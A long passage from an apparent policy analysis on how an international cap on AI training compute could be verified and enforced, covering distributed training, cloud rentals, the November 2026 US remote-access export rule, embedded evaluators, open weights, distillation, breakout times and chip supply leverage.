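Checks on large facilities work best if a large training run has to happen in one place. Developers have preferred to use a single site because chips in one building can exchange gradients quickly. A group trying to hide would prefer to spread its training across many sites, and *Mechanisms to Verify* predicts that violators will do this once large runs are illegal.

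New training methods make it easier to split a training run across separate groups of chips. In DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. With eight groups training small language models, DiLoCo performed as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

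This weakens connection limits too. On the one-megabyte link described above, a violator could exchange gradients for a 100-billion-weight model only about 39 times in 90 days. At 500 steps per exchange, that would permit about 19,000 steps, which approaches the length of a serious training run. It is unclear whether the method works equally well for such a large model over so many groups. An enforcer could require a slower link, but that would start to interfere with legitimate services that handle images or video.

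A developer can also evade inspectors who check each site separately by splitting a training run across sites. Seven data centres with 5,000 H100s each can each perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, well below a cap of 10^26, so inspectors who compared each site with the cap would find no violation. Together, the sites could exceed the cap. If coordination wasted a quarter of their computing power, the violator would need nine sites instead of seven.

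The inspectors would have to combine their records and look for common owners, shared code or regular traffic between the sites, which is much easier if all seven are in one country. With looser exports, more countries would have data centres of this size, and a violator could place one in each of seven countries, some of which might not share information with the others. Random re-running also takes more work. Hiding a run of 10^24 FLOP among ten sites with 50,000 H100s each raises the number of samples needed from about 470 to 4,700.

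*Mechanisms to Verify* concludes that enforcers should primarily track chips and their supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres, and that they may need to monitor even fairly small sites. Harack and colleagues take the same precaution by assuming that distributed training works. If they are wrong, their scheme will have been more expensive than necessary, whereas an enforcer who wrongly assumed the opposite could miss a violation.

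### Rented chips and the identity of the customer

A rented chip can be in one place and its user in another, as when Megaspeed rented chips to Chinese customers. The data centre's owner might truthfully report that it trains no models, because a customer is doing the training.

Cloud providers can respond by checking who their customers are. A careful provider would ask for company registration papers and the names of the ultimate owners, compare them with lists of restricted companies, check where the payments come from, and refuse anyone who failed. These checks have the same weakness as export licences, because a shell company may have genuine papers and a customer with a clean record may resell its access. Identity checks also don't show what the chips are computing.

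The provider's bills are more useful for enforcing a cap because they show how many chips each customer used and for how long. Multiplying those by peak speed gives the most FLOP the customer could have performed. A company that sells chips usually has no comparable record and, unlike the provider, can't stop a run partway through. For a compute cap, renting can therefore be safer than selling if the provider is honest and the enforcer can see the bills.

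No single provider sees everything a customer rents. Someone who rented 200 H100s from each of five companies could perform 10^24 FLOP in 29 days if the five groups of chips worked together efficiently, and each company would see only a fifth of the run. An enforcer would need all five companies to report to one body that added up rentals by the customer's ultimate owner.

### What the November 2026 rule covers

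The American rule on remote access, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), makes export licensing depend partly on who will use the chips. It covers data centres anywhere outside the United States. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will serve, on a large scale, customers whose ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. In American export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't avoid the requirement by not asking who the customers are.

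The requirement covers both direct and indirect access, so it still applies if a reseller stands between the data centre and the Chinese customer. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including whether people in the listed countries own or control them. The bureau decides applications case by case.

The rule also covers changes after delivery. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later starts renting large amounts to a Chinese company, its owner or operator must then get a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". For a foreign operator, losing access to the next generation of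 chips may be a more credible threat than an American fine.

Monthly reports exempt American-owned buyers in the five newly restricted countries, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Washington may also punish governments that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports or tightening chip licensing.

Several things fall outside the rule:

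- Rentals of up to about 760 H100s. The bureau adds together "linked data centers", which share resources and operate as a unified whole. It's less clear what happens if a customer rents from ten unrelated companies and connects the chips itself.
- Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that users see. The bureau considers them less of a security threat.
- Chips that stay in the United States. The licence requirement attaches to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, so a Chinese company renting from a data centre in Virginia appears to be unaffected.
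- Customers from everywhere else. A Brazilian, British or American company can rent any number of chips without triggering the remote-access requirement, unless a company from one of the listed countries ultimately owns it or uses the chips through it.

To enforce the exemption for recommender systems, someone has to look at the work the chips are doing or at a reliable record of it. Knowing who the customer is would not be enough. A social media company that rents 5,000 H100s could use them for recommendations by day and train a language model for twelve hours every night, reaching 10^24 FLOP in about twelve nights.

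The omissions make more sense in a rule aimed at rivals than in a universal cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants to undermine certain companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. An enforcer of a universal cap would have to worry just as much about a British company with 5,000 rented chips. The enforcer could still let that company rent them, as long as the provider kept records of their use and inspectors could test what the chips had done. A strict nationality rule with no record of use would help the enforcer much less.

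### Evaluators inside the developers

The main alternative to checking chips is to put independent evaluators inside the companies that build the most capable models. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its employees' access. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. It can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

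OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with four organisations that study AI systems: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Although neither company designed its arrangement to verify a treaty, an evaluator with broad enough access could read the training plans, add up the FLOP and ask the engineers about anything odd. The evaluator could also look for forbidden research that uses few chips, which chip-based checks would probably miss. None of this depends on where other chips are, so METR's staff would see just as much inside Anthropic if the United States doubled its chip exports.

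The arrangement also eases the conflict over secrets, since a company can show its code to a few trusted outsiders without publishing it. But trust between an American company and an American nonprofit does little to reassure the Chinese government. A treaty would need evaluators whom both governments accepted, working in both countries, which would revive the same fears about spying.

The number of companies that would need embedded evaluators depends on the cap on training compute. A few dozen teams might be enough to cover the organisations that could afford a run of 10^26 FLOP. Thousands of organisations could afford a run of 10^24 FLOP, and embedding evaluators in all of them is hardly realistic. Wider chip sales and rentals would increase the number of possible developers, though the existing evaluators would stay in place.

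Six people also cannot watch everything at a large developer. A company could run a project on a separate cluster and not mention it. To rule that out, evaluators would need compute accounting again, comparing the jobs they can see with all the chips the company owns or rents. They would at least start with a known company, a list of suppliers and employees who might talk. A hidden project elsewhere would have no evaluators, so the enforcer would have to find it through missing chips, unexplained power use, rental records or an informant.

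## What spreads without chips: model weights, copied abilities and training methods

A hidden project needs fewer chips if it can build on other developers' work. It can start from weights that another developer published, train its own model on a stronger model's answers, or take a method from a research paper. All of these can be sent over the internet, so they reach even a country that can't legally buy an H100. An enforcer with an exact count of the chips can therefore still underestimate what their owners could build with them.

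### Further training on published weights

Kimi K3.1 Pro was the most capable model with published weights at the start of December 2026. The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched it in October and published its weights on 4 November. It shares its base with the earlier Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Stored at four bits each, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, so a copy fits on an ordinary hard drive.

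Models like this trail the best closed ones by a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the lag grows daily until the next open release. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, finds that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026.

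A LessWrong post from May, *How far behind are open models?*, estimates that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can't easily train for a private test, so the longer estimate may have been more accurate that spring. All these measures cover only released models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

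To see what published weights do to a compute cap, take gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. By the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, its training took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times their draft treaty's cap. It is a mixture of experts that uses about 5 billion of its 117 billion weights for each token. Suppose someone trains it further on 10 billion tokens of specialised text, roughly 100,000 books. At six operations per active weight per token,

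further training = 6 × (5 × 10^9) × 10^10 = 3 × 10^20 FLOP

Sixteen H100s at 40% of peak speed would finish the second run in 13 hours. It is about 3,300 times smaller than the cap and 33 times smaller than the smallest run the draft would monitor, but the resulting model keeps the benefit of all the original training. The second run would need no more compute if OpenAI had used 10^26 FLOP to train the original model, provided the number of active weights was the same.

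If a treaty counts only the new FLOP in such a run, almost any further training is legal. If it counts all the FLOP ever used to train the model, gpt-oss-120B is over the limit from the start, and a hospital that tunes it on medical notes breaks the treaty. The draft gives models that predate the treaty a separate allowance of 10^23 FLOP. That is enough for about 330 runs like the one above, and equals about a fiftieth of the compute originally used to train gpt-oss-120B. This would permit ordinary adaptation and forbid large upgrades, but an inspector has little chance of noticing a 13-hour job on a legal cluster, and destroying the result achieves little while the original can still be downloaded.

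Further training can make a model much more capable. K3.1 Pro is a version of K3 that received substantially more post-training compute, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, while K3.1 Pro solved 81%. Without knowing how much compute Moonshot used, we can't tell whether an allowance of 10^23 FLOP would have prevented the improvement.

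Moonshot removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training before releasing it, and a version trained with that material was better still at hacking, solving 90.5%. The company said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026)). But anyone with the weights can train the model on the missing material, and restoring a skill the model mostly still has probably takes much less compute than Moonshot's own post-training did. Moonshot released K3's weights under a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, but such a licence mainly restrains companies with something to lose in court.

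The draft's memory limit gives some protection against misuse of the largest models. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so K3.1 Pro wouldn't fit at four bits per weight, and training it takes considerably more memory than running it. An owner could compress the weights further or keep some of them in ordinary memory, which would make the model run much more slowly. A model the size of gpt-oss-120B would fit easily.

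### Copying abilities through a model's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do this to make small, cheap versions of their own models, but competitors can distill those models too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the three companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

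Later campaigns were larger. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

In September the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of making distillation the core of their development strategy. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Fable 5 came out in early June and K3 was in use by August, so the data can only have influenced the later stages of K3's training.

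The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. There is good evidence that a lot of copying took place, but much weaker evidence about how far behind the Chinese companies would be without it.

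A compute cap barely affects this kind of training because it uses so little compute. Assuming an average of 2,000 tokens per exchange, 16 million exchanges contain 32 billion tokens. Training a model with 40 billion active weights on all of them takes about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below even the draft's monitoring threshold. Training it on the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba would take about 7 × 10^22 FLOP. These totals exclude the compute used to train Claude. A treaty could try to include it, but so much text on the web now comes from AI models that almost every new model would inherit some compute from earlier ones.

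The copier still needs a capable model to start with, and the cap does apply to that model's original training. Anthropic argues that chip controls limit large-scale distillation because it requires advanced chips. This argument is more convincing for training the base model, and for reinforcement learning on copied tasks, than for training on copied answers.

Copying may also be incomplete. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, gave K3 a simulated corporate network to attack. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. Such a gap may not last long. K3.1 Pro scored much higher on Moonshot's own test a few months later, though the two tests differ.

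The company that hosts the stronger model has the best chance of noticing the copying. Anthropic looks for huge numbers of similar prompts from coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and saw the company redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. The American agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. These defences work less well when a developer buys conversations that other people have had with the model. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers this route much harder to block. Closing an account stops further collection, but the copier keeps the answers it already has.

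### Methods that anyone can read

Kimi K3 also illustrates how published research spreads. It uses two design changes that Moonshot had recently published, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. One reduces the memory and computation needed for long inputs, and the other lets each layer of the network draw selectively on earlier layers. Moonshot said training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's because of these two changes combined with a sparser mixture of experts and better training and data recipes.

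A violator who started from the older methods and copied the whole gain could match the results of a 90-day, 10^24 FLOP training run using 128 H100s instead of 320. Copying all of it would be difficult because Moonshot hadn't disclosed its training data or methods when it announced K3, but anyone can use the published designs for free.

A better training method lets a developer build a more capable model with the same number of FLOP, which makes a compute cap less restrictive. Inspectors can't tell who has read a paper, and nobody can effectively withdraw it once others have copied it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that algorithmic improvements multiply compute rather than replace it, and that finding them takes experiments, which also need chips. That is a good reason to expect a compute cap to slow the discovery of new methods, but it gives much less reassurance about published ones,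 because readers don't have to repeat the failed experiments.

### Restricting research, and the objections to it

The draft treaty's ban on research toward superintelligence also covers research that endangers verification. Scher and colleagues worry about rising efficiency and about new approaches to AI that might need far less compute than today's. They warn that if efficiency kept improving, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try, and they see restricting a fairly small number of researchers as the alternative.

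The draft would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and would also have the inspectors who supervise training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP check that developers used only approved methods. An unfamiliar algorithm in one of these runs would be evidence of forbidden research.

One objection to the research ban is that it limits scientific freedom. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and defend it only because their goal requires it, since a compute cap alone doesn't stop algorithms from improving. They cite existing restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research, and would exempt AI for specific applications such as self-driving cars. They hope the ban will do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that it may have to be fairly broad within the field.

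Keeping the ban narrow would be difficult. DiLoCo, the method for training across distant groups of chips, makes inspections less effective, but it also helps an honest company that can't fit all its chips in one building. Much of ordinary AI engineering aims to get more from the same hardware. Efficiency would keep rising unless the ban also covered this work, and that would affect a large share of the field.

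A government with the power to track researchers could also abuse it. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence in the hands of a few companies would concentrate power far more, and that multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency would reduce the danger of abuse. Their first argument will persuade only people who already think superintelligence is a realistic prospect.

They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, which is few enough to interview. But the estimate assumes that people do the research. As AI systems take over more of the work, a secret project needs fewer staff who might reveal it. The draft is partly designed to stop development before AI can automate AI research. A treaty signed after that point would have to rely much more on monitoring chips, including those that only run existing models.

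### Why the limit has to come before the dangerous model

Scher and colleagues also argue that a halt has to begin before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by being run. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control inference as well as cap new training.

Inference is much harder to police because it takes so little compute. DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public, uses about 37 billion weights per token, so each token takes roughly 7 × 10^10 operations. At 10% of peak speed, 16 H100s could produce about 20,000 tokens per second. If R1 were dangerous to run, the draft's 16-chip allowance would be far too high, and inspectors would need to know what every small group of chips was running. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controls on inference would be more invasive than anything in their current draft.

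People can already do some harm just by running open models. In a report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, the open model GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet shipped into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. These are serious problems for software companies but well short of the catastrophe the draft is meant to prevent.

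Scher and colleagues argue against waiting for clearer signs of danger before halting development, because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear. Waiting could also leave very little time to negotiate a treaty. If a closed model turned out to be too dangerous to share, an open model of similar ability might follow in two to six months on Raschka's figures, or in eight to ten on the longest estimate. Developers might choose not to publish such a model. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Chinese developers seemed to be keeping their best models private, though Moonshot has since published both K3 and K3.1 Pro. Governments could also forbid publication, but the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against one, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

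Another objection is that society can adapt by building defences, and open models may help. Moonshot says these models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software. Scher and colleagues reply that attackers may gain the advantage first, even where defence eventually wins. The Firefox case fits this, since a fix existed and the attack worked only because users hadn't received it yet. Scher and colleagues add that defence against some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may never catch up. Their case for an early halt rests mainly on such dangers, because a few weeks' delay in patching browsers would hardly justify one.

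### What hosting leaves the enforcer able to do

A government that wants its hospitals and companies to use a strong model can get access to a hosted service or get the weights themselves. The two may look the same to a user, but they leave an enforcer with very different powers:

| Task | Hosted service | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse dangerous requests | The host can filter requests and answers | Whoever runs the model can remove the filters |
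| Find out who misused it | The host can search its logs | Nobody has a central record |
| Cut off a user | The host can close the account, though the user may return through a reseller | Not possible |
| Correct or withdraw the model | The host can do it for all users at once | Old copies keep working |
| Prevent further training | The host keeps the weights and can refuse | Anyone with enough chips can do it |
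| Prevent distillation | The host can detect some of it and limit use | The copier can question a private copy without limit |

Test results can hide this difference. When UK AISI and CAISI compared K3 with closed American models, they switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The closed models were better at hacking, but the safeguards would have made it harder for an ordinary customer to use them for that.

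An enforcer gets these powers only if the host cooperates or a court can compel it to. Users also depend on the host, which is a large part of why some of them want the weights. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and a model that diagnoses cassava disease on East African farmers' phones, even without a signal. Mozilla argues that these groups could not have rented what they needed.

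A model small enough to run on a phone doesn't threaten a compute cap, so an enforcer could leave its weights open. Mozilla's Swiss example, Apertus, is harder to accommodate. It is a national model that a public consortium trained on public supercomputers and released in full. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The draft would forbid another training run of that size even if the Swiss kept the weights private.

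## Responding when a limit is broken

Finding a forbidden training run doesn't stop it. Somebody has to decide what to do and then do it while the run is still going, so detection deters a violator only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < breakout time

where breakout time is how long the violator needs, once it openly breaks the limit, to reach the forbidden result. A late response achieves little. When the run ends, the violator can copy the weights onto a few drives and hide them, and destroying the data centre no longer gets rid of the model.

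### What the draft treaty allows

The procedure that Scher and colleagues propose begins with a question. A government that suspects a violation notifies the other government, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the complaint goes to the treaty's Executive Council. The council can call a challenge inspection, and the host country then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Beyond that, the draft offers a ladder of responses:

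| Response | Who can start it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection | The Executive Council, by consensus | Credible information, and inspectors whom both sides accept |
| More monitoring, or surrender of AI hardware | The Executive Council | Cooperation from the accused country |
| Trade and asset restrictions, visa bans | The council can call for sanctions, and members can impose their own | Enough countries taking part, and time for the measures to hurt |
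| Appeal to the UN Security Council | Any member | No veto from a permanent member |
| Cyber sabotage | Any member | A way into the target's systems, usually prepared long before |
| Seizing chips | Any member | Physical reach, for example to a shipment in transit |
| Military strikes on AI hardware | Any member | The exact site, and willingness to risk a war |

The draft calls the last three Protective Actions. A member needs credible evidence to take one, and must try the milder measures first unless time is short. It must also state publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews each action afterwards. Treaties usually leave such threats implicit, but Scher and colleagues state them explicitly because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences.

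The ladder of responses could fail if the United States or China broke the limit, because each has a veto on the council and could block an inspection of its own data centres or a finding against itself. The other would then have to act alone against a nuclear-armed state. The draft's precedents for forceful action all involve weaker targets: the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. The response in Iraq was also slow, since the bombing came seven years after the Gulf War that led to the inspections.

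A country could also leave the treaty. The draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its large groups of chips. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are hard to build, and cite North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. A government that had decided to leave and exceed the limits would have little reason to give up the chips it needed during the notice period.

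### How quickly a violator could break out

Suppose a government expels the inspectors and puts 100,000 H100s in one place to work on a single run. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, together they perform 4 × 10^19. They would complete 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours and 10^26 in about 29 days.

The table gives the times for other stocks. Its last column shows how much the violator could compute in six days. That is the draft's five days for an explanation plus 24 hours for access, assuming the council decides instantly.

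| H100s working together | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Computed in six days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 289 days | 2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 50,000 | 14 hours | 58 days | 1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 879,000 | 47 minutes | 3.3 days | 2 × 10^26 FLOP |

The last row uses the number of chips that BIS approved for China. This is an extreme case, because those chips were meant for several companies and it would be very hard to make so many work efficiently on one run. The times are minimums, since real projects lose days to breakdowns and failed attempts. However, a violator could write the code and collect the data before openly breaking the limit.

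Exports shorten breakout time even if the enforcer's records are perfect. In the earlier calculations, N counted only chips whose location or use the enforcer didn't know. In an open violation, N counts every chip the government can obtain, including those inspectors have already counted. An exporter who gets full reporting in return for larger sales does a lot to address the risk of secret runs, but the reporting doesn't make breakout time any longer.

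A low cap does have one advantage here. Exceeding the cap is only dangerous if the resulting model is dangerous, and the two may be far apart. If D is the amount of compute that produces a dangerous model and C is the cap, then

time left after the cap is broken = (D − C) ÷ (N × s)

Nobody knows the danger point, the amount of compute at which an AI system would become dangerous. If it were 10^26 FLOP and a developer with 100,000 H100s broke a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the rest of the world would have about four weeks to respond. If the cap were also 10^26 FLOP, there would be no time to respond. A stricter cap therefore gives more warning, though it is harder to verify. The warning shrinks as algorithms improve. If better methods cut the danger point sixfold, the four weeks would become less than five days.

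Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a country decided to flout the agreement, existing chips might let it move too quickly for others to intervene. If the world instead dismantled its chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, and everyone would notice. They would still keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and because they think strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would be enough to stop a rogue state.

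Resident inspectors might cut the time to detect a violation from months to hours, but they don't slow the training run, and governments still have to decide and act in the time that remains. Enforcement therefore depends mostly on political will. Governments would probably have to agree in advance on their response, since a few weeks is a short time even for imposing ordinary sanctions.

### Cutting off supply

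Governments can also stop sales to whoever broke the limit. This is far less dangerous than a strike, and it hurts the buyer most when they are relying on further deliveries.

The American remote-access rule of November 2026 shows how fast that can work. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, relays reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers already on order. Data centres that had signed Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had put loans on hold. All this took about two weeks. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to a summary of the firm's findings (AIAIAI.FYI,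 *SemiAnalysis*, 2026).

These operators were vulnerable because they were still growing and needed American chips to do it. A buyer that already has enough chips would be less vulnerable. If it had 100,000 H100s and 5% failed each year without being replaced, about 77,000 would still work after five years. They would complete 10^26 FLOP in 37 days, compared with 29 for the full stock. The buyer would fall behind commercially as everyone else bought newer chips, and that prospect might well deter it from breaking the limit. But this harm would take years to build up, which is too slow to interrupt a training run that takes about a month.

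Withholding spare parts and software support is even less effective, because an owner can strip broken servers for parts and installed software generally keeps running without updates. Withholding service probably works better against chipmaking machines. Tarun Chhabra, who runs national security policy at Anthropic, calls servicing really important in a September 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, and also wants tighter limits on components for those machines.

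Rented compute is the easiest to withdraw, because the operator can end a customer's access without touching the hardware. But the law can delay that step by months. During the November rule's 90-day grace period, a tenant with 10,000 H100s could perform 3 × 10^25 FLOP, thirty times the draft treaty's cap. A rule meant to stop a breakout would therefore need a grace period of hours.

Scher and colleagues mention ways to get similar control over chips that a country owns. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's large clusters. New chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working, or countries could keep their main data centres on the territory of a third state, which could seize them. The draft requires none of these measures. They would cut the time to act from weeks to minutes, but a government would have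 to trust others not to use the switch in an unrelated dispute.

A threat to cut off supply also loses force once the buyer can go elsewhere. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* that Huawei is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt for its AI chips. If it could sell large numbers of chips there, an American threat to cut off either country would mean much less unless Beijing joined in. China can also withhold supplies of its own. In *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, written testimony to the Senate, Chhabra (2025) says that Beijing rations critical minerals, rare earths and magnets to the United States and its allies.

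China also already has a large stock of restricted chips, which would keep running even if exports ended tomorrow. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips there draw more than 1.5 gigawatts. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so that is enough power for roughly a million H100s, and newer chips do more work per watt. The estimate comes from a firm that sells such data, but it falls within Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips.

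### Whether tight controls create a rival supplier

The most serious objection to tight controls is that they destroy the leverage they are meant to protect. If China can't buy American chips, it has to make its own, and once it can do so, nobody outside China can count chips at the factory or threaten to stop deliveries.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the commercial version of this argument in remarks prepared for a closed interview with two House committees on 1 December 2026. He said that restricting American suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected home market in which to build its scale, technology and standards. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), he compared this to "the same mistake we made with 5G", the mobile networks in which Huawei became a leading supplier. In May 2025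 he had said that export restrictions had strengthened Chinese competitors.

The Trump administration accepted at least part of this when it approved H200 sales. Barber (2026), in *Nvidia’s Grip on AI After Huang*, describes the policy as a bet, which Washington eventually backed, that selling advanced chips to approved Chinese customers would keep them building on American technology. Even when BIS tightened the rules in November, it said it was committed to promoting global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. Chinese commentators agree that controls backfire. Zhang (2026), in *Nvidia CEO’s exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech*, a report in the state-run Global Times, cites experts who say that tighter curbs won't stop China and could prompt more innovation there.

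Huang's argument is about American influence, but it also applies to verification. An enforcer can learn a lot from a licensed sale by Nvidia but almost nothing from a delivery inside China. However, sales may not always keep buyers visible. Barber reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has ties to China's military and is on an American blacklist, bought two H200s from a Chinese supplier for about $123,000. The procurement record doesn't show how the chips entered China or who sold them along the way.

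Chhabra replies that China will replace foreign suppliers whatever Washington does. American action against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei during the first Trump administration, Chhabra says, had already convinced Beijing that dependence was unwise. Chhabra adds that in other industries China has followed the rule "buy it until you can make it", then pushed out the foreign supplier. Chhabra sees "next to no likelihood" of stopping this and asks what the United States should do in the meantime, arguing that more American chips would give Beijing time to fill the gaps in its own production.

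Chhabra also doubts that software will keep customers loyal. Anthropic trains models on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google on its own TPUs, so companies with purely commercial motives have already found ways around Nvidia's CUDA. A determined state could probably do the same.

This reply is strong for a race that lasts a few years, but less reassuring to someone who wants to enforce a treaty for decades, because it concedes that the chokepoint will end. If Chhabra is right, denial gives an enforcer time before China has its own supply, and the enforcer would have to use that time to win inspections inside Chinese factories. The draft treaty would require China to accept monitoring of new chips. It would also restrict research into better AI chips and better ways of making them, which would keep China in second place. Beijing might find that hard to accept, particularly if it expected to catch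 up soon.

Both sides have money at stake. Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, according to Hendrix's transcript, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, who would be stronger with more chips, and it has few Chinese sales to lose because it already refuses to serve companies with majority Chinese ownership. These interests are a good reason to look for evidence from other sources, though they don't make either side's argument wrong.

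### What is known about Chinese chips

Such evidence is thin. Chhabra testified in December 2025 that the best American chips are about four times as capable as China's best, and that chips designed by American companies are produced in greater numbers, probably by a factor of about 100. The figures come from June 2025 testimony by two Commerce Department officials, Jeffrey Kessler and Howard Lutnick, so they are about eighteen months old.

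Even if that gap still held, it would reassure an American company much more than an enforcer. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world added about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. A hundredth as many chips, each with a quarter of the capability, would add about 32,000 H100-equivalents a year. That would hardly matter in a race, but it is enough for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP, or for a hundred simultaneous runs of 10^24 FLOP. So even on the most dismissive estimate, China can already supply a violator without Nvidia's help.

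凤凰网's *出口管制埋下伏笔！黄仁勋离职前英伟达已遭遇国产芯片冲击* (2026) reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market fell from 55% in 2025 to 34% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's rose from 20.3% to 28%. The article attributes the shift to export controls but doesn't name the source of its figures.

Those numbers don't show that Huawei made more chips. Suppose the market was 100 chips in 2025, of which Nvidia sold 55 and Huawei 20. If Nvidia's sales then dropped to 23 and everyone else sold as many as before, the market would shrink to 68, Nvidia's share would be 34% and Huawei's would be 29%, slightly more than its reported share. Huawei's output has still very likely grown, because demand for AI chips has.

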